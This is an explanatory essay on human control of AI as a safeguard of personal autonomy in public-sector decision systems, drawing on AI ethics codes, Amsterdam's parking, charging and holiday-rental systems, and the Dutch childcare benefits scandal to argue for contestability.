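# Human control of technology as a safeguard of personal autonomy against public AI systems

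## What the principle says and which systems it concerns

Human control of technology is the principle in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics that people should design and use AI systems so that humans can intervene in what the systems do. Governments, companies and campaign groups have included it in their AI ethics codes. When they give a reason for it, the reason is usually autonomy, a person's effective ability to govern their own life.

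The principle is especially important for the state. A shopper who dislikes one website's recommendations can use another, but someone whose benefit claim or parking payment a public body checks by computer has no alternative. Alfrink (2024) draws the same contrast in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis in design research from Delft, saying that citizens, unlike users and consumers, cannot choose whether public systems affect them.

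### Three components in 36 codes

The standard comparison of these codes is *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020), from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. It covers 36 documents that set out principles for AI and sorts their contents into themes. One of the themes is human control of technology, which has three components.

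Human review of automated decisions means that a person affected by such a decision can ask for another person to reconsider it, and 33% of the documents include it. The ability to opt out goes further by letting people choose not to be subject to an automated decision at all, but only 8% of the documents include it. A larger share, 64%, contain a general requirement that people be able to intervene in the system's actions, which doesn't specify who can intervene or when. Overall, 69% of the documents contain at least one of the three.

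A little arithmetic makes these figures more telling. Out of 36 documents, the shares come to 12 with human review, 3 with an opt-out, 23 with the general capacity and 25 with at least one of the three. Even if no document had both review and opt-out, the two together would cover only 15 of the 25. So at least ten documents, and at most thirteen, endorse human control in general terms while including neither of the components that a person on the receiving end could invoke. That is 40% or more of the codes that endorse the principle at all. (The count measures how often a component occurs, not how much force it has, and the codes address AI in general rather than public bodies in particular.)

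Autonomy is the usual reason given for human control, as Alfrink notes in discussing the Harvard comparison, but the codes differ on what people should control. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, concern control over the delegation of decisions. They state that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and that the delegation should serve objectives humans have chosen. The Montréal Declaration, a Canadian code, concerns people's control over their own lives. It asks developers and users to respect autonomy "with the goal of increasing individuals' control over their lives and their environment", which an AI system may increase or reduce.

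The difference matters once a public body is involved. Suppose a city buys a model that flags households for inspection. Officials chose to delegate part of the work and chose the objective, so the city has met the Asilomar wording before the model flags anyone. But meeting it doesn't ensure that a flagged household has any more control over its life. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about the Asilomar wording, and the psychologist Joshua Greene raised the general form of this worry. He could not see what would count as a violation, because some human has in some sense delegated every decision that an AI system makes.

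Greene also asked how one can delegate anything to a flexible system without delegating everything, when so many background assumptions go unstated. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, raised a different doubt, telling Conn that speed and complexity already rule out meaningful control in fields such as algorithmic trading. I would not apply that doubt to public administration without changes.

A trade is over in milliseconds, but a parking fine or a benefit decision can nearly always wait a day for someone to review it. Money, staff time and the rules about who may ask for a review limit human control of these decisions more often than speed does.

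*Responsible AI* (2024), an article in the McGill Law Journal, criticises the Montréal Declaration on different grounds. It counts the Declaration's way of "individualizing" AI systems among the "binaries that bind", and it proposes that responsible-AI projects treat the systems and their regulation as infrastructure and as a subject of continuing political conflict. On that view, adding up each person's control over their own life leaves out control over the system that everyone shares.

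The strongest version of the principle comes from the Public Voice Coalition, an alliance of civil-society groups. Its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) include a "termination obligation", which requires an institution that has set up an AI system to shut it down if human control of the system is no longer possible. In its explanatory memorandum, the coalition calls this the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system, on the grounds that systems must remain within human control. The same guidelines give every individual a right to a final determination by a person. But the termination obligation applies only when human control is no longer possible, so it does not cover a benefits system that wrongly cuts off thousands of claimants while its managers can still switch it off.

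In the Harvard comparison, Fjeld and colleagues place the "ability to appeal" under accountability, not under human control. The classification is defensible, since an appeal asks an institution to answer for what it did, whereas human control concerns someone's power to change the outcome. In practice, a single procedure involves both, because one person appeals and another reviews. Contestability, a system's openness and responsiveness to dispute, therefore draws on both themes, and looking only at the human-control figures will undercount the codes that offer people some way to object.

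### Public AI systems and the people around them

Alfrink defines public AI as adaptive data analysis and processing that is used to "enhance, assist, or automate decision-making in the public sector". The definition does not require machine learning, so software that follows fixed rules can qualify. Governments use such analysis in child protection, public housing, health, social protection, security and taxation. A public AI system consists of this analysis and the people and rules around it.

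Amsterdam's parking enforcement shows why the people and rules around the software need to be included. Camera cars photograph number plates, and software reads them and checks whether each driver has paid or holds a permit. If no payment arrives within five minutes, a parking inspector looks at four photographs and issues a fine unless there are exceptional circumstances. A driver who gets a fine can view the images on a web page and object. Anyone who examined only the plate-reading software would miss the five-minute rule, the inspector and the web page, which are where people can intervene.

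The city added the inspector's check only after the cars were on the road, when it became clear that some circumstances, such as unloading at the kerb, might justify an exemption. This fits Greene's point about background assumptions well, since everyone knew that a van driver might stop to unload, yet the original procedure did not allow for it.

Systems of this kind involve three roles. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the driver. The operator is the public body that runs the system and is responsible for it, here the municipality. The official is the operator's employee who uses, checks or overrides the system's output, here the inspector. A company that supplies the software is not the operator, even if nobody at the municipality could rebuild it.

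The word "user" can confuse these roles. In research on how people interact with computers, a user is typically someone who works with a model's predictions, which in a public body means the official. Alfrink observes that much of the research on explanations has concentrated on such users and less on decision subjects. Sometimes one person is both a user and a decision subject. A driver who charges a car at one of Amsterdam's smart charging stations uses the station and is also subject to its decision about how fast the car will charge.

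### The official, the decision subject and the public

The term "human control" does not specify who has control. In a public AI system, it can be the official, the person the decision is about, or the public, and each controls something different.

An official with override power can set aside the system's output before it takes effect. This control works case by case and depends on what the official notices and has time for. Decision subjects have control, normally only over their own case, when they can object and obtain human review, or can opt out. The public has control when citizens can decide, through elected representatives, legislation or direct participation, whether an operator uses a system at all, for what purpose, and with which data and rules. This public control covers every case at once but gives no individual a say in their own.

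An official's control over an AI system does not give control to the person affected by the decision. In 2020 Amsterdam began a pilot with a model that scores reports of suspected illegal holiday rentals. A civil servant sees the report, the score and an explanation, and decides whether to investigate. The civil servant can disregard the score, but may use this discretion for or against the resident, or not at all. The resident, who could be fined €8,700 to €21,750 for a violation, may not know that a neighbour has made a report or that a model has scored it. Alfrink points out that without this information an investigation can seem to come out of nowhere.

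An operator can also let its software issue decisions with no official in between and still hear objections afterwards. In the parking case, the inspector's check and the drivers' web page are separate, and the city could have built either one without the other. Alfrink calls the inspector's check "human review", but strictly it is a form of override, because it happens before the fine and no driver has asked for it. The distinction matters in practice because an inspector who looks at four photographs does not know what the driver would have said.

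Public control is independent of both. A city council could openly debate a fully automated system, consult residents and approve it by a large majority. The system would then have democratic backing, but the individual would still have no one to turn to. Conversely, a thousand drivers could successfully contest their fines without anyone changing the rule that produced them. Individual disputes lead to control over the system only if someone collects them, looks for a pattern and has the authority to act on it.

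The people who hold control can also interfere with one another. If elected representatives have set a rule and an official overrides its results out of private sympathy, the official gains control that the public loses. Human control can increase, in the sense that humans can step in at more points, without giving more control to the person whose life the decision affects.

The three components from the Harvard comparison show how uneven the codes are about who holds control. The decision subject can opt out. Human review needs two people, since the decision subject requests it and an official carries it out. The general capacity to intervene, by far the most frequent component, has no fixed holder and could belong to an official or to an engineer with access to the off switch. Alfrink's summary of this component is imprecise because it has "subjects" intervening in the system's actions,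 which is much more demanding than requiring that somebody be able to intervene. None of the three components gives the public as a body a say over whether the system should exist.

### Current international texts

The most widely used intergovernmental wording is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised on 3 May 2024. It lists individual autonomy among the values that should be respected by "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who deploy or operate AI. To respect these values, they should put in place safeguards such as "capacity for human agency and oversight". Under a separate provision on transparency, they should also provide information that enables people adversely affected by an AI system's output to challenge it.

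The OECD's 2024 revision added a safety provision under which mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour. This is broader than the Public Voice's termination obligation, because a risk of undue harm is enough to trigger it even while the system remains under control. It is also weaker, because it calls only for these mechanisms to exist, whereas the Public Voice would oblige the institution to terminate the system.

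The OECD text gives the decision subject, one of the three holders, a way to start a dispute but little means of resolving it. It contains no right to human review and no opt-out. The provision closest to a duty to reply requires AI actors to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries. The preamble calls for a well-informed public debate about AI, but the principles do not let the public decide on any particular system. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment, and adhering states are expected to do their best to implement them.

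The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone further by drawing up a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Article 7 commits each party to measures that respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and Article 8 to adequate transparency and oversight requirements. Articles 14 and 15 concern remedies and procedural safeguards. The convention largely leaves each state to decide who may intervene and how.

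The treaty does not yet bind anyone. In October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period, before it enters into force. The European Union is not a member state, so all three of those ratifications are still missing, and the treaty cannot take effect before February 2027.

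## How a public AI system can harm a person's autonomy

Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that some codes that protect autonomy never define it and that others use the word for quite different protections. The European Commission's expert group on AI ruled out "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation", while the aim in other documents is for people to keep their power to decide. These aims require different measures. For example, a ban on covert political advertising would not help a passenger in a driverless car who wants to take over the steering.

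### Authenticity and agency

Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at Oxford, divides autonomy, the effective capacity for self-governance, into two conditions. Authenticity means that people's beliefs, values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency means that they can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. Either condition can fail without the other. For example, a voter who has fallen for targeted falsehoods may act freely on beliefs that are not her own, and a benefits claimant with clear values may lack the money to act on them.

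AI can damage authenticity through manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, often covertly. It can also do so through adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want only what is on offer. This may happen when an algorithm preselects what they see. Deception can damage authenticity too, because people cannot form sound judgments without adequate information.

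A biased AI system can damage people's agency by denying them opportunities, such as access to health care, and large-scale surveillance can damage it by restricting their basic freedoms. People who hand over more and more decisions to AI may lose the competence to make them. Prunkl also lists paternalism, in which a system overrides people's wishes in order to benefit them, though she thinks fully paternalistic AI is mostly a future concern.

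Her examples of damaged authenticity come almost entirely from online platforms: recommendation systems, Cambridge Analytica's attempt to manipulate voters, and a Facebook experiment that swayed users' emotions. A public body deciding on a benefit does not need to persuade anyone, because it can refuse, fine or investigate people whatever they believe or want. The typical harms of government decision systems are therefore lost opportunities and lost freedom. Loss of competence is another, but it mainly affects officials who stop judging cases for themselves.

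The division is not strict, however. A mother who has seen a repayment demand ruin a neighbour financially may decide that she never wanted childcare benefit anyway. This is adaptive preference formation, and it happens here without any platform's involvement. For such cases, Prunkl borrows a test from the philosopher John Christman, who counts a desire as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. She concludes that observing behaviour isn't enough and that someone has to ask the people concerned. A public body therefore cannot tell from a low number of applications or objections whether people accept a system or have given up on it.

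In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham treat authenticity as evidence of autonomy rather than a strict requirement. They put more weight on "substantive independence", meaning circumstances that leave a person a range of attractive options, some financial independence and freedom from other people's arbitrary power. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (2021) similarly counts material, economic and legal resources among the aspects of autonomy. These broader accounts suit the public sector, where the harm is often financial.

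Another criticism is that discussions of autonomy in AI are too individualistic. Alfrink (2025), in *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, argues that people's ability to govern themselves also depends on the institutions and social norms around them, and that the meaning of autonomy varies with context. Rubel and colleagues accept much of this, and say that any plausible modern account treats people as members of families and communities. But they keep the individual's claim against arbitrary interference, and their test for decision systems builds on that claim.

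### The reasonable endorsement test

Most government systems neither deceive people nor force them into a choice. Why, then, would a bad score violate someone's autonomy as well as being inaccurate?

Rubel and colleagues argue that people who can form their own sense of what matters deserve to be treated according to reasons they could accept. They derive this from Kant and from the social-contract theories of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Under their reasonable endorsement test, an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. People can endorse a principle because it suits their own values or because it sets fair terms of cooperation, so a landlord who hates the rental rules may still have to accept them. The test concerns hypothetical endorsement, so it can be used where nobody has a real chance to consent, as with most public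 systems.

Whether people could endorse a system depends on four factors. The book develops them using the example of IMPACT, a scheme that the public schools of Washington, DC, used to find and dismiss ineffective teachers. The schools fired roughly the bottom 2% of teachers by score in 2010 and roughly the bottom 5% in 2011. A large part of the score came from a value-added model, a statistical method meant to isolate a teacher's contribution to pupils' test results.

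Reliability here means consistent but not necessarily perfect accuracy. Teachers can endorse evaluation by results and still have reason to refuse a measure that identifies the wrong people. The American Statistical Association warned that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores, and that value-added estimates have large standard errors even with several years of data. Poverty also distorts the measurement. The share of students from low-income families ranged from nearly a quarter in the city's wealthiest ward to 88% in its poorest.

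Responsibility concerns the inputs. Two teachers might both score badly under a system that measures learning correctly, one because of not assigning suitable work and the other because of a classroom without working air-conditioning. Only the first is responsible for the low score. Rubel and colleagues add that people sometimes could change a factor but shouldn't have to. A teacher could perhaps repair the air-conditioner herself, but a school cannot reasonably hold it against her if she doesn't. Rubel and colleagues offer no general account of which demands are reasonable, because this varies too much between fields.

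The book calls the stakes perhaps the most important factor. Teachers might welcome even a rather unreliable score as private feedback, but the same score becomes much harder to accept once their jobs depend on it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, raises the same issue. Its maker designed it for decisions about supervision and treatment and warned against using it for sentencing, but a Wisconsin court had a COMPAS report when it sentenced Eric Loomis.

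Relative burden concerns how a system's burdens are divided among groups. An uneven burden counts against a system if it is arbitrary, reflects a morally unjustifiable distinction or adds to a group's existing disadvantage. A system's accuracy cannot settle whether it burdens groups unevenly, as the book's simplified version of COMPAS illustrates. In this example, the tool rates 200 of 300 Black defendants and 50 of 150 White defendants as high risk. In both groups, 80% of those rated high risk reoffend, so the rating predicts reoffending equally well for both. But 40 of the 300 Black defendants (13%) are rated high risk and do not reoffend, compared with 10 of the 150 White defendants (7%).

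The gap widens if one counts only the people who do not reoffend, the more usual way to calculate a false-positive rate. The book also assumes that 20% of the low-risk defendants reoffend, so 120 Black and 90 White defendants never reoffend. The tool wrongly rates 33% of those Black defendants and 11% of those White defendants as high risk. Rubel and colleagues suppose that the difference arises because police stop and search Black citizens more often. They compare this tool with one that misclassifies both groups at the higher rate of 13%, in a city whose police do not discriminate. The second tool treats White defendants worse and Black defendants no better, but they find it less objectionable because its burdens fall evenly.

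The test has no formula for combining the factors, and the list of factors is not meant to be exhaustive. It omits fairness because a system that everyone could reasonably endorse would be fair for that very reason, so including fairness would make the argument circular. Some circularity remains, because deciding which distinctions are morally unjustifiable requires a view of fairness from outside the test.

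### Information, domination and agency laundering

A system that passes the test can still wrong someone by leaving them uninformed. Rubel and colleagues distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's plans and values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand and evaluate one's own situation, whether or not one can change it.

Two cases of private background checks show different reasons for giving people an explanation. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a screening company confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced drug charges. She later found at least ten other companies with wrong information about her. She needed to know where the errors came from to get them corrected, so an explanation mattered for her practical agency. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left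 him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. The manager of her building refused him because a screening product reported a disqualifying criminal record, without giving details. Mikhail had no convictions. By the time Arroyo learned the reason, she could do little with it, but she still had a claim to know why she could not look after her son at home.

A person has a claim to information for practical agency only if the system has restricted what they can do in some significant part of life and the information helps to correct or mitigate the effects. This claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge things for which the person is responsible. The person has a parallel claim to have false data corrected. For cognitive agency, high stakes are enough to support a claim to information, but the person needs to know only that an algorithmic system was involved, what its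 main limits are and which factors counted. A sufficiently important competing interest can outweigh any of these claims.

The book also makes freedom a condition of autonomy, and understands freedom partly as non-domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it, as in the usual example of a slave with a kind master. According to Alfrink, the view combines non-domination with the ability to govern oneself and with agency of good quality, which others can impair by playing on people's emotions or cognitive limits.

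The Houston school district's use of value-added scores to dismiss teachers is an example of domination, though Rubel and colleagues discuss it mainly in terms of reliability. The district refused to correct errors in the scores, partly because a correction meant rerunning the analysis for the entire district and would change other teachers' reports. Teachers with good scores were as vulnerable as those with bad ones, since no teacher could make the district correct a mistake.

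Agency laundering means hiding one's own responsibility behind a system. Alfrink describes it as attributing causal responsibility to an actor other than oneself, and Rubel and colleagues regard concealing responsibility as, in many cases, a distinct wrong. Suppose a dismissed teacher asks for the reason and the district answers that the software gave her a low score. The answer may be true, but it leaves out that the district bought the software, decided to use it for dismissals and chose the cut-off. It also leads her to argue about a number when she should be arguing with the people who decided what would follow from it.

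### Three systems in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's smart charging stations, its parking enforcement and its holiday-rental model differ enough to show how the factors interact.

Of the city's 2,503 public charging stations for electric cars, 452 (18%) belong to a smart scheme called Flexpower. These stations charge faster when solar energy is available. Their speed depends on the grid and the supply of renewable energy, which drivers are not responsible for, so the scheme does badly on that factor. Alfrink nevertheless thinks that drivers may accept it. The system is reliable, and little is at stake because kerbside charging is generally a secondary way to charge. It also models grid capacity for the city as a whole, so no neighbourhood gets slower charging than another.

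That judgment depends on the driver. A taxi driver with nowhere else to charge loses income when charging is slow in the afternoon, so more is at stake. The relative burden would also change if the operator began to model capacity by district. Information alone would not fix this. When a design project gave drivers explanations at the charge point, many found that the explanations came at the wrong moment and gave them no control.

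Parking enforcement by camera car does more harm. The software can misread a number plate, and a photograph may not show that a driver had a good reason for stopping. Fines can be substantial and increase notably if a driver does not pay on time. Alfrink points out that the errors may also repeatedly affect the same people, such as couriers who unload at the kerb or parents who drop off children at daycare. Amsterdam also uses the cars to find stolen vehicles and vehicles of interest to the police or the public prosecutor, and an error there could mean more than a fine for the driver.

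After deployment, the city fixed some of these problems by adding an inspector's check and a web page for objections. The check makes the system more reliable, and the page lets drivers correct errors. Neither does much about relative burden, because a courier still has to spend working time on each objection, even if every one succeeds, while an office worker with a parking permit never sees the page.

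Amsterdam's model for illegal holiday rentals, part of the city's effort to control mass tourism, needs the full test. Its developers estimated the probability of housing fraud by applying random forest regression, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to data on reports the city had already investigated.

The training data cover only the reports that officials chose to investigate, so they contain no outcomes for the reports that officials put aside. If officials followed up reports about some kinds of household more readily than others, the data will contain many outcomes for those households and few for the rest. The scores may still be accurate, but the city cannot establish from these records that they are accurate for all households.

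Alfrink's main objection concerns residents' responsibility for the system's inputs, which include their gender, birth date and family composition, as well as the address and characteristics of the property. Nobody chooses their gender or birth date. People have some choice over whom they live with, but that does not entitle a city to expect them to change their family composition to look less suspicious. The property is a harder case, because a flat's size and location may well affect whether tourists would pay to stay there, and most people could probably accept that inspectors consider them. Still, these features describe the flat rather than anything the resident has done.

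The municipality could reply that personal data make the score more accurate. Rubel and colleagues accept a similar reply about COMPAS, which takes gender into account. Men commit certain crimes more often than women, so a tool without gender could systematically overestimate women's risk. But this answered only Loomis's complaint that he carried an unfair burden as a man. He was still not responsible for his gender. To use the same defence, Amsterdam would need evidence of a comparable pattern in illegal letting for gender, birth date and family composition.

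A resident who has let nothing faces a visit from inspectors, which Alfrink notes can be unpleasant in itself. A resident who has broken the rules faces a fine of €8,700 to €21,750, and fines of this size have raised concern about disproportionate enforcement for minor violations. Offenders can also have grounds for complaint, even though they are responsible for what they did. An offender can accept that illegal letting deserves a penalty and still ask why the city inspected her home rather than that of another offender with a different birth date.

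Whether the relative burden is acceptable depends on how fruitless visits are distributed across groups. If the score repeatedly led inspectors to visit large families who had done nothing wrong, and those families also tended to be poor, the system would add to an existing disadvantage. Alfrink reports no such pattern, but the inputs make it possible, which is a reason for the city to publish the figures.

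Residents who never hear of the report or the score lose some of their cognitive agency. The city has a fair reason not to announce a visit, because an offender could clear away the evidence. Once the inspectors have left, however, the city could disclose the report, the score and the main factors without harming the investigation. Residents whom the inspectors found innocent have the strongest claim to this information.

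On balance, most residents could reasonably endorse a system that ranks reports by what they allege and what the property is like. The present inputs are much harder to endorse, especially if residents never hear of the score. The civil servant's discretion helps only if it corrects for these faults, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it does.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Such faults have also caused harm on a national scale in the Netherlands. Dutch parents can get childcare benefit, an income-related payment towards the cost of daycare. In 2013 the tax administration, which pays the benefit, introduced a risk classification model for applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model used examples of correct and incorrect applications to give new ones a risk score. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.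 An official manually checked applications with a high score, but was not told why the score was high.

In a 2020 report, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the tax administration's use of applicants' nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million. Nationality is also close to the worst possible input under the reasonable endorsement test, because it has no bearing on whether a form is correct, and suspicion based on it falls on people who often face suspicion already. The model thus contributed to the loss of autonomy by exposing parents to investigation on grounds they could not change and did not know about.

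However, officials had to act on a high score before anyone lost money, and in many cases they acted without the model. A fraud team investigated childminding agencies and treated an agency's customers as a group of suspects. The National Ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) examined one of these investigations, in which the tax administration stopped the benefits of 232 families without properly examining each family's case. Parents sent in documents and then waited, often for very long periods, for a decision on their objections. Officials also classified many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which excluded them from the normal instalment plans for paying a debt. The parents lost practical agency and any protection against arbitrary power, because nobody was obliged to look at their evidence in time.

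Until October 2019, the tax administration and the highest administrative court interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not show they had paid their full share of childcare costs had to repay the benefit for the entire year, not just the disputed part. A small gap in the paperwork could therefore create a debt of many thousands of euros. Families whose working lives depended on paid childcare lost the childcare as well as the money, and with them many of their real options.

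In *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Nearly 70,000 later applied for compensation, and the state has recognised well over 30,000 of them as victims. These totals include parents whom the tax administration wronged in ways that did not involve the model, so they do not measure the harm that the model did.

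### Would the same bureaucracy do as much harm without AI?

Much of the harm in the Dutch case did not require AI. The 232 families lost their benefits through a human investigation, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined a parent even if an official had selected their file at random. Simple automation can also be the main instrument of harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts based on averages of people's annual income. Rubel and colleagues concede that many of their arguments apply to a wide range of social and technical systems.

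But the model did affect who came under suspicion and whether they could find out. A nationality indicator affects every application the model scores, while a prejudiced official affects only the files they handle. Rubel and colleagues also suggest that people understand human arbitrariness fairly well and have rules of thumb for dealing with it, which they lack for algorithmic systems. That seems true of the parents but less clearly true of investigators, who can find an indicator written into a model more easily than a caseworker's habit of mind. The Data Protection Authority could establish that the system used nationality because the indicator was part of the system.

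A public body that could remove a defect in its AI system is not excused from doing so because the system is better than the old procedure. Defenders of these systems can argue that human officials are biased and arbitrary too, so a flawed model may still be an improvement. Rubel and colleagues call this a reasonable criticism, but reply that the old procedure and the new system are not the only choices. They cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using the predicted cost of treatment as a measure of need. Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick White patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify. Rubel and colleagues think the algorithm probably still helped both groups compared with having none. Obermeyer and colleagues then built a version based on health conditions, which worked similarly well for both groups.

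A public AI system can also increase people's autonomy. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* finds that AI may enhance agency, authenticity and autonomy in relationships, as well as undermine them. In the public sector, the most plausible gains are for agency. A benefit that arrives in the week someone loses a job leaves them more choice about the next job than one that arrives three months later. Consistency helps too, because people can plan around rules that give the same result whoever handles the case. Rubel and colleagues accept that IMPACT had some of this advantage, since a teacher's standing with the school's administrators carried little weight in the score. But a consistent procedure also repeats its mistakes, so the gain depends on how easily people can get them corrected.

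Speed also has a drawback, as the childcare benefit shows. The tax administration paid the benefit in advance, based on estimates, and settled the difference afterwards. Parents got the money quickly, which let them take up work, but they could not know whether they could keep it. When the tax administration reclaimed money, the families had long since spent it on daycare.

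## The argument from autonomy to human control to contestability

Many of the Dutch parents would have lost less if they could have made somebody look at their evidence in time. Alfrink starts from harms of this kind and argues that public AI systems need to be contestable. He makes the argument in a few pages of his thesis without numbering the steps, which come to this:

1. Public AI systems can harm the autonomy of the people they decide about.
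2. To respect those people's autonomy, an operator must ensure that people can intervene in what its system does.
3. AI systems and the people who make them are fallible, and nobody can find every error in advance.
4. Therefore, a public AI system should be open and responsive to dispute, over its design as well as over single decisions.

The childcare benefit model and the Houston teacher scores are enough to show that such systems can harm autonomy. The rest of the argument depends mainly on two claims, that respect for autonomy requires that people can intervene and that developers cannot remove every error in advance. If developers could remove every error, an operator could respond to the harms by building a better system and letting nobody interfere with it. Errors would be a purely technical problem if respect for autonomy did not require that people can intervene.

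Alfrink thinks it is not enough to offer people information instead of a way to intervene, partly because drivers at Amsterdam's smart charging stations saw little point in explanations that gave them no control. He also reports an analysis that divides a system's legitimacy into three parts: who had a say in it, how its process runs and what results it produces. Transparency mainly helps with the process, while a right to human intervention helps with the results. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) similarly argue that contestability has distinct advantages over transparency and explainability in software that supports expert decisions. One advantage is that people can dispute a decision without fully understanding how it was made. A driver with a parking receipt, for example, can do so without knowing why the software misread her number plate.

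The step from intervention to dispute is the weakest, because the people who intervene could all be officials. A city could let its parking inspectors cancel any fine and still refuse to hear drivers' objections. The argument needs an extra premise to rule this out, and there are two candidates.

The argument from knowledge for contestability is that decision subjects often know something relevant that nobody at the operator knows, such as why a van stopped where it did, so an operator that never hears from them will miss errors it could have corrected. The argument from power is that an operator that never has to answer to the people it decides about has them at its mercy, even if it decides every case correctly. Alfrink draws on both without separating them. But on the argument from power, contestability is part of what autonomy requires, whereas on the argument from knowledge it is a way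 of getting decisions right, and something else might do that better.

Alfrink also goes too far in saying that contestability "ensures" that public AI systems respect autonomy. A city could answer every objection promptly and with reasons, yet still use residents' birth dates to decide whom to inspect. The claim that respect for autonomy requires contestability is more plausible.

### What counts as contesting a decision

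Alfrink took his first inspiration from Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on CORE-MI, a system that automatically evaluates psychotherapists' counselling sessions. The counsellors wanted to be able to contest its reports, and the researchers described contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions". They worried especially that someone might use the scores "as a blunt assessment tool". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists the four strategies that Hirsch and colleagues recommend: test the model to make it more accurate, make its output legible through explanations and confidence scores, train its users, and keep monitoring it for systemic problems.

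As Lyons and colleagues point out, the psychotherapist in this example is both an expert user and a decision subject. The definition therefore didn't need to specify which of the two does the challenging. In a public body they are usually different people, which makes the definition ambiguous. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which applies ideas from administrative law, avoids this problem by using two terms. Designing for *contestability* means letting expert users explore a system and give it feedback so that it produces better decisions. Designing for *contestation* means giving decision subjects a way to appeal, which may not involve any contact with the software.

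The legal scholar Marco Almada defines contestability as the possibility of human intervention, including before a system makes any decisions. Developers choose how to represent people in data and models, and these choices can do harm long before anyone is notified of a decision. Almada therefore recommends "contestability by design", in which a representative sample of the people concerned takes part in development. This broader definition is useful because much of what was wrong with the childcare benefit model was already in its list of indicators. But the definition still covers an official who changes an output without hearing anyone's reasons.

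Sarra defines contesting a decision as an "articulate act of defense", in which a person uses arguments to engage with the substance of the decision. This requires more than intervention or voicing disagreement. The person needs to know how the decision came about and why the operator thinks it was right in this case. Somebody then has to reply to the person's arguments, in what Sarra calls a "dialectical exchange". A human in the loop does not satisfy this definition if the person cannot talk to that human. A fully automated reply would not satisfy it either, because Sarra thinks computational logic can only explain how a decision was made.

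Henin and Le Métayer start from the operator's side, distinguishing an explanation, which describes how a system reached a result, from a justification, which appeals to a norm outside the system. Someone who contests a decision claims that it is wrong by such a norm, so an explanation cannot answer the objection. Suppose a benefits office explains that it rejected an application because it arrived a day late. The applicant may accept this explanation and still argue that the law excuses people who were in hospital. On this view, a system that nobody can contest lacks legitimacy because nothing obliges its operator to justify its decisions. Alfrink adds that the reasonable endorsement test could provide grounds for such disputes.

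*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), a position paper, takes the opposite approach to Sarra by allowing other automated decision systems, as well as humans, to contest a decision. This could catch mistakes with little effort, so it fits the argument from knowledge. But it does not address the argument from power, since two computers can settle a dispute about someone who never hears of it.

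Amsterdam's camera cars show how much the definitions differ. If the photographs leave the inspector in doubt, a colleague rides over on a motor scooter to look at the car. This clearly meets Hirsch and colleagues' definition, since humans are challenging a machine's prediction. But suppose the driver stopped because her passenger felt faint, and she has taken him into a pharmacy. Both in the photographs and from the scooter, her car looks like any other parked car. By Sarra's standard, nobody has contested the decision, because no one has asked the driver anything and she doesn't yet know there is a decision to contest.

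After the fine, the driver has six weeks to object on the city's website. This satisfies Sarra's demand for an exchange of arguments, however short, if an official considers her reason and tells her whether a medical emergency counts as an exception, and why. A standard letter stating that she did not pay within five minutes would not be enough, because it explains the fine without addressing her reason.

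Alfrink and his co-authors combine these ideas by defining contestable AI as open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle, with a "procedural relationship" between decision subjects and the humans who control the system. The argument from power depends on this last element, which comes from Sarra.

### Collingridge on ignorance

The premise about fallibility owes much to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. People therefore decide about new technologies under what Collingridge called ignorance. This is worse than risk, in which one can list the possible outcomes and estimate their probabilities, because the list is incomplete and more careful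 forecasting will not complete it.

He advised preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply once they discover a mistake, even if another option looks better on the current forecast. Alfrink concludes that operators should monitor their systems continuously, keep the ability to revise them and reverse their decisions, and avoid technologies that make failures costly or changes expensive.

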